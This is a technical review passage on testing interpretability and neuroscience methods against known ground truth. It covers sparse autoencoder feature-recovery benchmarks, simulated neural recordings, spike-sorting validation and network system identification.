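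Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good recovery of the true features, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let f₁ point along the first axis and f₂ along the second, both with strength 1, and let f₂ fire only when f₁ does, as "poodle" implies "dog". The activity is then either (1, 0) or (1, 1). An SAE with the true directions needs two latents for (1, 1). An SAE whose second latent points along (1, 1) needs only one latent for either activity, so it reconstructs equally well with fewer active latents, and the training objective favours it. But its second latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with f₂, and its first latent stays off whenever f₂ is present, which researchers call *feature absorption*. If f₂ accompanies f₁ half of the time, the first latent detects f₁ with a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, for an F1 of 0.67.

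### Good reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four types of SAE on data whose features fire independently. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and gave each feature a 0.625% chance of being present, so about 20 were active in each sample. They set the number of latents to 3,200 and the target number of active latents to 20, matching the data, although nobody could know these numbers for a real network.

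BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the known features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because TopK allows exactly 20 latents for every sample, so training has fewer other ways to represent the data.

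In the second version, some features occurred much more often than others, as seems to happen in real networks, with frequencies ranging from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. All four types of autoencoder now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost entirely the most frequent ones.

The feature frequencies largely explain how an SAE can reconstruct so much with so few features. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore greatly reduce its error by representing the common features properly and approximating the rest. Yet TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others with the same explained variance.

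TopK's near-perfect score in the first version shows that the data contain enough information to find the features, so a lower score from another type can't be explained by a lack of information. We have no such evidence for the rarest features in the second version, and perhaps no method could have found them from the available samples.

A more realistic simulation could be easier in some respects, although Korznikov and colleagues say it would only be more difficult. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, a latent that points exactly along a feature of strength 1 also picks up interference from the other 19, with a standard deviation of about √(19/100), or 0.44. With 160 features active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, the corresponding figure would be about 0.26. Real networks have correlated features and other difficulties, but their size reduces this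 interference.

### Freezing parts of an SAE on real language models

On real networks, SAE researchers rely on indirect measures. To find out whether these measures depend on learning the right features, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three versions in which they had restricted part of the SAE to random values:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
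- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The test used four measures. The first was explained variance. The second was interpretability, in which one language model describes what makes a latent fire and another tries to predict from the description which passages will activate it. The third was probing, which checks whether a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a single latent. The fourth was causal editing, which changes the latents for "Paris", using those for "Tokyo", and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French.

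In the main comparison, the best frozen version on each measure scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The table gives average scores for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
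| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single frozen version matches the trained SAE in every column. Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests on two models and two SAE types, and full training gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. The scores are therefore close but not equal. The probing gap is still very small for SAEs that are supposed to differ in whether they have found any features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

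The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out a close match. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, the best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically reach a similarity of about 0.09 with a feature. A soft-frozen SAE could therefore have learned a lot about the true features, so its editing score doesn't show that random directions are good enough. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and its editing score was clearly lower.

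A separate problem with the editing test is that an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the frozen ones between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test provides almost no information about either kind.

Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen TopK SAEs also stayed competitive on Gemma-2-2B, and they concluded that TopK's success in the simulation was an artefact of the simple setup. That conclusion doesn't follow, because they had argued that these measures don't show whether an SAE has found the true features. TopK might recover far more of Gemma's features than the other types do, even if the measures don't show it.

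They describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs in general. Other work on real models is consistent with that criticism. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines concepts in advance, such as "the actor is the subject of the sentence", and reports that TopK SAEs reconstruct well but match these concepts less closely than SAEs trained with the concepts as labels. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that SAEs can behave alike without having reproducible features.

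### A larger simulation with related features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a simulation that is closer to a language model in size and structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, and siblings never fire together. A child fires more strongly when its parent does. Weak random correlations link features across the set. Firing frequencies follow a power law, from 40% of samples down to 0.05%.

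They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they reasoned that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. They trained five types of SAE at seven levels of sparsity, with five random seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same, so fewer dimensions meant more overlap between features. More overlap lowered the explained variance for the other types, but for Matching Pursuit it raised the explained variance and lowered MCC and F1. When directions overlap heavily, some latent will point roughly the right way for any piece of activity, and Matching Pursuit will find it because it repeatedly searches for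 the latent that best fits the activity not yet explained. A researcher who didn't know the true features would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

No SAE exceeded an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of each feature, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activity therefore contains enough information to detect these features much better than the SAEs do, at least when labelled examples are available.

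### Whether it is a lower-bound test

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a "lower-bound test". They argue that because it is built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, an SAE type that fails on it is unlikely to work on real language models. This is the argument from failure again, and it holds only if the simulation is no harder than a language model in the ways that matter.

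SynthSAEBench may be harder than a large language model in one respect, because its features may overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure overlap by the average similarity between each feature and its closest neighbour, which is about 0.15 in their simulation. They estimate that a billion features would produce roughly this much overlap in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The billion is a guess, but the exact number matters little because overlap grows only with the square root of its logarithm. The number of dimensions matters much more. They calculate that even ten trillion features would overlap by less than 0.1 in a model with 6,000 dimensions or more. An SAE type that fails on SynthSAEBench because of overlap could therefore do better on a large language model.

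With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, an SAE can reduce its error by mixing several features into one latent, so perfect recovery would go against its training objective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and say that recovering features cleanly with too few latents is the problem to solve. That goal is reasonable if SAEs for language models are also too narrow, which seems likely, though nobody can count a language model's features to check.

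They also argue that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to language models because it reproduces five known patterns:

1. Matryoshka SAEs score well on SAEBench, the main set of benchmarks for SAEs on language models, even though they reconstruct poorly.
2. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score badly on SAEBench.
3. SAE latents detect concepts less well than classifiers trained on labels.
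4. Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.
5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

The third and fourth patterns would probably appear in almost any simulation. A classifier with labels has an advantage over a method without them, and a detector that fires more often usually catches more and raises more false alarms. The first two patterns are better evidence because they concern the ranking of SAE types, which could easily have come out differently. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew all five patterns beforehand, and they adjusted the training of Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs to work better on the synthetic data. The simulation would be more convincing if it had predicted something about language models that researchers then confirmed. The finding about Matching Pursuit and overlap could lead to such a test, since it is new and implies a prediction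 about models of different widths.

### Why Matryoshka SAEs do well in one study and badly in another

Matryoshka SAEs were the best type in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simulation and among the worst in Korznikov and colleagues', probably because of differences in feature hierarchy. When some features are general and frequent and others are special cases of them, the first group of latents can represent the general ones. But when features are independent and equally frequent, no small group of them can reconstruct the activity alone, so the first latents reconstruct it better by mixing many features.

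This can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench. There they measured recovery as the average of the best cosine similarities.

| Type | Explained variance (k = 20) | Recovery (k = 20) | Explained variance (k = 100) | Recovery (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
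| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Here k is the target number of active latents. Matryoshka came last again, on data with plenty of hierarchy. There are several differences between the two studies that could account for this:

- **The competition.** Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include plain TopK in their main comparison, so the studies don't disagree about which of the two is better. They do disagree about Matryoshka against BatchTopK and JumpReLU.
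- **The training recipe.** Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs have many *dead latents*, which almost never fire, when few latents may be active. They added a separate loss for each group of latents to revive them, which improved the results, especially at low sparsity targets. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own simulation.
- **The number of active latents.** Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried from 15 to 45, with the best F1 for Matryoshka somewhere around 25 to 30. The two values that Korznikov and colleagues tried, 20 and 100, lie on either side of the true number, 34.
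- **The measure.** MCC allows each latent to match only one feature, while the average best similarity has no such rule, and the two may also average over different sets of features.

The training recipe seems the most likely cause, though nobody has run both recipes on the same data with the same measure. The results for BatchTopK SAEs also suggest this. They scored only 0.32 and 0.49 for Korznikov and colleagues, but all 35 SAEs in a later study that followed Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's recommended settings, including BatchTopK SAEs, had an MCC between 0.56 and 0.79. The result of a recovery test always depends on how the SAE was trained as well as on its type, so one poorly tuned run can make a good type look useless.

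*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also changes the benchmark. It trains SAEs with 16,384 latents, one for each feature, and turns off the rule that a stronger parent feature strengthens its children, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the standard setup.

### Grading the benchmarks

Researchers can also use data with known features to test the indirect measures they apply to language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs, seven of each of five types, on SynthSAEBench and adapted three SAEBench tests to the synthetic features. A good test should rank the SAEs roughly in order of their true quality.

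*Sparse probing* checks how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, such as one that recognises doctors partly by gender. It ablates the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) starts with separate classifiers for several related classes, such as professions. It ablates the N latents whose removal most harms one classifier and measures how much more that classifier's performance drops than the others'.

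The table shows the rank correlation between scores on each test and each of the two measures of true quality. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Test | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combinations of features | 0.87 | 0.51 |
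| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

TPP at its usual setting of N = 10 is unrelated to MCC and tends to rank SAEs in the reverse order of F1. SCR does reasonably well at N = 10 but gives higher scores to worse SAEs when N is large. Sparse probing does best, although it stops being useful for comparing the best SAEs. Almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, while their MCC scores varied widely.

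Chanin counts a test as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1. MCC scores the directions of the latents against the ground truth, and F1 scores when they fire. The rule is lenient because an SAE with more active latents can improve on MCC while getting worse on F1. Sparse probing on single features tracks only one of the two.

The study also included a perfect oracle, an artificial SAE whose directions and firing exactly match the 4,096 most frequent features. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at N = 10. The oracle may score poorly because it keeps the unwanted attribute in just one or two latents, so ablating ten also removes other information. Whatever the cause, SCR at N = 10 can't serve as a measure of quality, because it scored a perfect SAE below imperfect ones.

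Chanin also made degraded controls, two with random weights and one in which he shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents. He applied the shuffling and one of the random controls to a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Shuffling barely changed the probing score, from 0.858 to 0.857, and left the interpretability score at 0.790, because neither test uses the decoder. It cut the causal editing score from 0.697 to 0.290. Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with a frozen random decoder had kept a much higher editing score, but its encoder could adapt to the random directions during training. The SAE with random weights scored 0.744 for probing, and Chanin warns that people could mistake this for a weak but meaningful result.

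Much of the problem is noise. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE and estimated how large a difference between two single runs must be to be credible. For probing with one latent, the threshold was 0.035. That is about the size of the gap Korznikov and colleagues found between trained and frozen SAEs, though the threshold is too strict for their result because they averaged three runs.

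Chanin tested how much his conclusions about SCR and TPP depend on the simulation. Across three variants of SynthSAEBench with different frequencies or strengths, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. This is weak evidence of instability, because each variant had only five trained SAEs and a rank correlation over five items can change a lot by chance. His conclusions have better support from activity in a real model. On Gemma-2-2B, the SCR and TPP scores at N = 500 fell as the SAEs trained for longer, although reconstruction kept improving.

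The audit also weakens the case that results from the simulation transfer to trained models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso supported their simulation partly by showing that it ranks SAE types as SAEBench does, and Chanin then used the simulation to argue that two of SAEBench's tests are unreliable. The rankings may agree mostly because of the tests that passed the audit, such as sparse probing, but confirming this would require recalculating the rankings without the other two.

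### If features are not sparse linear directions

All of these simulations assume that a feature is a direction, but real networks may store some features differently. For example, a network might place the time of day on a circle, which needs two dimensions, so that 11 p.m. lies next to midnight. An SAE could cover the circle with a dozen latents, each for a couple of hours, and reconstruct the activity well. But no single latent would represent the whole feature, and it isn't clear how to score recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention two possible extensions: features that form curved surfaces, and features shaped by the way attention mixes its inputs.

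They reply that the simulation favours SAEs, because SAEs were designed for this setting. People often excuse the failures of SAEs on language models by saying that the linear representation hypothesis may not hold exactly. In the simulation it holds perfectly and SAEs still struggle, so departures from the hypothesis can't be the only cause. This is a good argument, but it applies only to SAEs that fail the test. A high score shows only that an SAE works if networks store features the way the simulation does.

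Even if features are linear, the simulation can still be too easy. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes a complication found in some networks, where a few dimensions have a large value that hardly changes from one input to the next. If one dimension is always about 1,000 and a latent starts with a weight of −0.01 on it, that dimension contributes −10 to the latent. When everything else contributes only a few units, the latent never fires, so it gets no signal to learn from.

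Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the size of the average activity divided by the size of its variation. They confirmed the effect by adding a controlled offset to synthetic data. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ also predicted the share of dead latents at the start of training, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for the two ways latents die. The same SAE had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the average activity first reduced the share of dead latents at the start of training from 98% to under 5%.

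SynthSAEBench adds a constant offset of length 0.5 to activity whose average length is 28. An SAE recipe that would lose most of its latents on AlphaFold3 could therefore score well on the benchmark.

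## When success on a simulation carries over to a real system

According to the *argument from success*, a method that finds 90% of the connections in a simulated circuit should also find about 90% of those in a real one. This inference works only if the simulation resembles the real system in every respect that affects the method's accuracy. Other differences don't matter. For example, the shapes of the simulated neurons are irrelevant to a method that uses only spike times, but they can matter a lot to one that uses voltages from an electrode.

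Success on a system with a known mechanism is a reason to trust a method on a real system only if the known system is no easier for the method, while failure is a reason to reject the method only if the known system is no harder. A simulation with no noise and every neuron recorded is easier than a real brain, so it can give good reasons to reject a method but very little reason to trust one. InterpBench and SynthSAEBench try to show that their tests are not too easy by checking that their networks or data behave like real ones. Neuroscientists have more direct evidence for a few of their methods, because they have both simulated recordings and real recordings with a known answer.

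### How a good score can mislead

The easiest way to get a good score is to generate the data from the same model that the method assumes. In *calcium imaging*, for example, neurons contain a fluorescent indicator that glows more brightly after the neuron fires and then fades. Many analysis methods assume that the glow keeps a fixed fraction of its brightness from one video frame to the next. If that fraction is 0.9, one spike produces brightnesses of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Subtracting 0.9 times the previous brightness from each value correctly gives one spike followed by zeros. But if the method assumes 0.8, it returns 1, 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which adds up to 2, twice the true activity. This error won't appear in a test that simulates the data with the same fraction the method assumes.

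A simulation can also be too simple to contain the complications that cause mistakes. For example, a method might report a spike whenever the voltage exceeds four standard deviations of the noise, in a recording with 30,000 samples a second. If the noise is normally distributed, it crosses this threshold about 0.95 times a second. If the neuron fires five times a second and the method catches every spike, the precision is 5/5.95, or 84%. But if the noise is three times as large in 1% of the samples, as might happen when an animal moves, it crosses the same threshold about 28 times a second, and the precision falls to 15%.

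Including every known complication in a simulation has drawbacks too. Głąbska and colleagues ran their thalamocortical model on 64 nodes of a supercomputer. Each job usually waited one to three days to start and then ran for eight to ten hours, so a hundred variations would take over a month of computing. When they wanted to save every type of current separately, they cut the model to a tenth of its size. Somebody also has to set all the extra parameters, including those that make no difference to the method being tested. A large model can still be wrong, and Głąbska and colleagues had to switch off the direct electrical connections between neurons in theirs, partly because nobody had tested them enough in the version they used.

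Developers can tune a method to the test. If they try 20 versions, all with a true accuracy of 80%, on a test that measures accuracy with a random error of three percentage points, the best version will score about 86% on average. They will publish that version, but on fresh data it would average 80%.

### Building recordings with known sources

An electrode in the brain picks up currents from thousands of cells, so the same recording could come from many different sets of sources. A biophysical simulator starts from the sources and calculates the recording. For each small segment of each neuron, it calculates the current I crossing the membrane. If the tissue has the same conductivity σ everywhere, a segment at distance r from the electrode adds I/(4πσr) to the voltage. Anyone can do this calculation with the data that Głąbska and colleagues saved, without rerunning the network.

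*Laminar population analysis* splits the slow part of an electrode recording into contributions from the cells of different cortical layers. To find out what each contribution should be, Głąbska and colleagues ran the whole simulated thalamocortical network and saved its spikes. They then disconnected all the neurons and played back the spikes of one population at a time, so that any change in the voltage came from that population. They did this for four layers and used the results to validate a generalised version of the analysis. This test would be impossible in an animal, because silencing the other connections would also change the activity of the population under study. Głąbska and colleagues also used the simulated data to study the physiological meaning of the components from a different decomposition method.

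The same data give a reason to be careful with realism, because a simulation could get every current nearly right and still produce a badly wrong recording. Głąbska and colleagues found that the currents through excitatory synapses and active channels each contributed about ten times the final total to the slow signal, because the contributions mostly cancel. If one contribution is +10 and the others add up to −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the first by 10% makes the total 2.

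*Multimodal Modeling of Neural Network Activity* (Hagen, Næss and colleagues, 2018) describes LFPy 2.0, software that extends this calculation from electrodes inside the brain to electrodes on its surface and on the scalp, and to magnetic fields outside the head. To calculate scalp signals, it represents each neuron's currents as a dipole (a source and a sink a short distance apart) inside a model head of four nested spheres with the conductivities of brain, fluid, skull and scalp. Hagen and colleagues used it to calculate all these signals from one detailed network. They suggest it could be used to validate analysis methods and to compare candidate models of the brain with experiments.

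A tester using such software has to give the method a different head model from the one in the simulation. In the study of unknown brain interventions described earlier, the method met its recovery criterion only when the skull's conductivity matched the value the method assumed.

Simulators are especially useful in calcium imaging. Benisty, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Review of data processing of functional optical microscopy for neuroscience*, list a "severe lack of large-scale ground truth data" among the field's challenges. *Inference of neuronal network spike dynamics and topology from calcium imaging data* explains that experiments can't easily fill this gap. To learn how noise or frame rate affects a method, researchers would have to image many neurons while recording their spikes with electrodes, and repeat this at each noise level and frame rate.

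NAOMi, short for Neural Anatomy and Optical Microscopy, simulates the whole process. It fills a block of tissue with blood vessels, cell bodies, axons and dendrites, calculates how light travels through the tissue, converts spikes into fluorescence, and scans the block to produce a video. Researchers have used it to check quite different things:

- *Decontaminate Traces From Fluorescence Calcium Imaging Videos Using Targeted Non-negative Matrix Factorization* tests a way of removing light that leaks into a neuron's signal from its surroundings. The researchers varied the frame rate, video length, number of neurons, laser power, noise and type of indicator. They also lowered the concentration of the indicator from the simulator's 200 micromolar to 10, to match experiments better.
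- *Improved inference of latent neural states from calcium imaging data* tests whether a method can find a few hidden variables that drive many neurons. The researchers replaced NAOMi's own random spikes with spikes from 30 neurons driven by three hidden variables.
- *Rapid detection of neurons in widefield calcium imaging datasets* uses simulated videos to train a program that finds neurons. NAOMi imitates a microscope that scans the tissue point by point, so the researchers rewrote the optics for one that lights up the whole field at once.

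The twentyfold change in concentration shows how far a simulator's default settings can be from a particular laboratory's conditions. The test with hidden variables has a different limitation, which is that the researchers extracted each neuron's signal using its true outline. This was a sensible way to keep errors in finding the neurons from confusing the comparison, but anyone with a real video has to find the neurons first, so the measured accuracy leaves out some of the errors they will make.

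### Why one method needed several kinds of simulation

Heiko Schütt and his colleagues dealt with the conflict between control and realism by running several tests. Their paper, *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, covers a method that measures how differently a brain region responds to each pair of stimuli, arranges these differences in a table, and identifies which model predicts the table best. A model may predict the table best only because of the particular people or pictures in the experiment, so they wanted to estimate how much the result would vary with new people and new pictures.

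To count false alarms, the researchers needed two different models that were exactly equally good, which they could build only with artificial data from a normal distribution. On these data, the standard tests that allow for new people but not new pictures gave up to 60% false positives for 40 simulated people, when the target was 5%. The new tests stayed below 5%. For more realistic data, they divided the method's estimate of its own uncertainty by the true variation over repeated simulations, so that a correct estimate gives 1.

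They did this on three kinds of data. In the first, they took one layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, as the true model and tried to identify it among all the layers. They averaged the activity of nearby units to imitate the small blocks of tissue that an fMRI scanner measures, then added the delayed response of blood flow and some noise. Because the data were simulated, they knew the true model and could vary the people and the pictures freely. Some other layer did significantly better than the true one in only about 1.5% of cases.

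Schütt and colleagues thought this simulation might still miss some of the structure of real measurements, so they also resampled real fMRI data. They treated the full dataset as the population, drew small experiments from it, and tried to tell which brain region each came from. This gave them real signals and realistic noise, but the dataset contained only five people, too few to test generalisation to new ones. They also used calcium imaging from six visual areas in mice, which has very different statistics and let them resample the animals as well as the pictures, repeats and cells.

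The correction at the centre of Schütt and colleagues' method worked on both the network simulation and the mouse data. The standard *bootstrap* estimates variation by repeatedly resampling the data. Resampling people alone captures the variation between people plus the measurement noise, and resampling pictures alone captures the variation between pictures plus the noise. Resampling both at once counts the noise three times. If the true variances are 1 for people, 2 for pictures and 1 for noise, the right total is 4, but the three procedures give 2, 3 and 6. Schütt and colleagues double the sum of the first two and subtract the third, which gives 2 × (2 + 3) − 6 = 4. The correction will very likely work on a new dataset of reasonable size, because they have explained the error as well as tested the correction several times.

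In the simulations with AlexNet, the analysis systematically picked the wrong layer when it ignored the scanner's averaging of nearby activity, even though the right layer was among the candidates. Resampling real data couldn't have exposed this error, because the "true" answer for each region came from the same scanner and processing as the small experiments. Resampling shows whether a conclusion from a small sample agrees with one from a large sample, and both could be wrong about the neurons.

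### Spike sorting on simulated and real recordings

Spike sorting allows a more direct check on transfer, because researchers have tested the same programs on simulations and on real paired recordings. In *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, Jeremy Magland and colleagues ran ten sorters on 650 recordings of both kinds, with about 35,000 known neurons, nearly all simulated. They scored each known neuron by the sorter's best match to it.

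The rankings on real and simulated data partly agreed. In recordings from single electrodes, MountainSort4 was the most accurate sorter on both, slightly ahead of WaveClus. Klusta did worse than the others on most sets of either kind. Tridesclous was among the best on two simulated sets and on real recordings from the retina, but much less accurate on most of the others. KiloSort2 had a higher average accuracy than its predecessor KiloSort, especially on real recordings, but KiloSort found more neurons with an accuracy above 0.8 on simulated ones. The average covers only neurons with strong signals and the count covers all of them, so this isn't quite a reversal. But a developer who used only the simulated count would have rejected a change that helped on real data.

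Most sorters also had much lower precision than recall on real recordings, whereas on simulated recordings their precision was often higher than their recall. Magland and colleagues suggest that even the sophisticated simulations may not reproduce real firing and noise. The voltage threshold example showed the same pattern, since a little extra noise hardly affects the detection of real spikes but adds many false ones. False spikes matter to users because they can make two neurons look as if they interact.

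The real recordings are also imperfect as a standard. One set has 15 known neurons, and only 11 of them had signals strong enough for any of the sorters. With so few neurons, splitting one in two or merging it with another can change a sorter's average score by 0.05, which can determine which sorter ranks first. Most of the recordings last around ten minutes, and only three of the simulated studies explicitly include drift, the slow movement of the probe relative to the tissue, so the scores may not apply to recordings that last for hours. A second electrode identifies only one real neuron, so it can't reveal neurons that a sorter has made up. In the simulations, where every spike has a known source, KiloSort2 produced more of these false neurons than any other sorter.

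Developers of at least four of the ten sorters used the benchmark to improve their software, so they may have tuned it to the benchmark's recordings. Magland and colleagues expect the effect to be small because the recordings are so varied and each sorter uses the same settings on all of them. They think it is certainly smaller than the bias in papers that introduce a new sorter, where the authors choose the simulations. *HTsort*, which introduces a new sorter, also criticizes validation by a method's own developers and uses public data alongside its own simulations. A varied collection protects against tuning to the quirks of a few recordings, but not against tuning to something that all the simulations share and real recordings lack.

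*Community-based benchmarking improves spike rate inference from two-photon calcium imaging data* (Berens, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition for methods that infer spikes from calcium imaging, in which the right answers were hidden from the entrants. *Robustness of Spike Deconvolution for Neuronal Calcium Imaging* (Pachitariu, Stringer and Harris, 2018) compares such methods on several real datasets with known spikes. On data not used for fitting, a simple method that only requires activity to be non-negative beat all the others, probably partly because the more flexible methods had more ways to adapt to the recordings used for fitting.

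Even a score measured on real neurons may not carry over to other real neurons. *Spike Rate Inference from Mouse Spinal Cord Calcium Imaging Data* tests this for CASCADE, a program that learns to infer spikes from recordings in which the true spikes are known. The researchers compared a version trained mostly on mouse cortex with one retrained on spinal cord neurons whose spikes they had recorded. They tested the retrained version on each neuron after training it without that neuron. The comparison measures the loss in accuracy from moving to a new tissue, which can't be measured on cortex alone.

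### Picking out a known network

Researchers often compare artificial networks with the visual system and treat the network that best predicts the brain's activity as the best model. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, asked whether this procedure would find the right network if that network were among the candidates. They replaced the brain with a known network and tried to identify that network from its activity.

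The six candidates had very different designs. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional and apply the same small filters across the whole image. CORnet-S has recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 mixes information between patches of the image with fully connected layers. Each design served as the target in turn. The candidate with the same design as the target had learned from the same images but, except for MLP-Mixer, had started from different random weights. Han and colleagues showed the networks 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer.

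They used two common scores. Linear regression predicts each target unit as a weighted sum of the activity in one candidate layer, and the score is the median correlation between predicted and actual responses. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the layers as wholes:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two layers' responses, with one row per picture, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

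With regression, the right network had the highest median score for most target layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. When ResNet18 was the target, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the target had recurrent connections. Some neuroscientists have made this kind of inference about the brain, partly because recurrent networks predicted its activity better. With CKA, the right network always scored highest, though some others came close. The gap became large when Han and colleagues used all the target's units, so part of the difficulty comes from recording only some of them.

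The choice of images also affected how clearly the right network stood out. Han and colleagues measured this by taking the difference between the right network's score and the average score of the others, then dividing it by the sum of those two scores. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6, for instance, would give 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. This index was higher for objects and natural photographs than for images of texture and noise, even in the early layers, which researchers usually compare with the early visual areas. The number of images may explain some of this difference, since there were only 135 images of texture and noise and at least 3,000 of every other kind.

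Scientists don't expect any candidate model to have the brain's exact design, so they are more likely to ask whether the brain does something like convolution or something like attention, the main operation in transformers. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three target networks, leaving out the target's own design. The two families' average scores did not differ significantly in 15 target layers with CKA and in 10 with regression. In the other layers the averages differed, but the individual networks varied so much that a researcher who tried only a few could easily have picked the wrong family.

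On recordings from macaques, very different networks got similar scores, with a standard deviation of at most 0.023 in three of the four visual areas. AlexNet also predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. A model with the brain's own design might therefore not score noticeably higher than existing networks.

Han and colleagues call their results an upper bound, because the targets had no noise and the sample of 3,000 units was generous. They estimate that the coverage of typical brain recordings would correspond to between 1 and 200 units per layer. A method's failure in their study is therefore good evidence that it would also fail on real recordings. Schütt and colleagues almost always found the right layer of AlexNet, partly because their candidates included the very layer that had produced the data, with identical weights. Most of Han and colleagues' candidates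 shared only the target's design. Success when an exact copy of the truth is among the candidates is weak evidence that a method will work when the best candidate is only similar.

### Networks that perform tasks as stand-ins

Another group of methods is meant to infer the *dynamics* of a neural population, the rules by which its activity changes from moment to moment. Developers have usually tested these methods on *chaotic attractors* such as the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions never settle into a steady state or a repeating pattern. The exact rules of these systems are known, but the systems are hard to model because small differences in their state grow quickly.

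Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, argue that chaotic systems with few dimensions are poor stand-ins for neural circuits. Such systems don't compute anything and have no external inputs. Networks trained to do tasks tend to be less chaotic, presumably because unpredictable activity would make their behaviour unstable. And our varied behaviour suggests that the brain's activity has many dimensions. The researchers therefore train networks on three problems: remembering the sign of the last pulse on each of three channels, performing a set of cognitive tasks, and moving a simplified limb to a target. They convert the networks' activity into artificial spikes, fit the method being tested to the spikes, and compare the dynamics it infers with those of the trained network.

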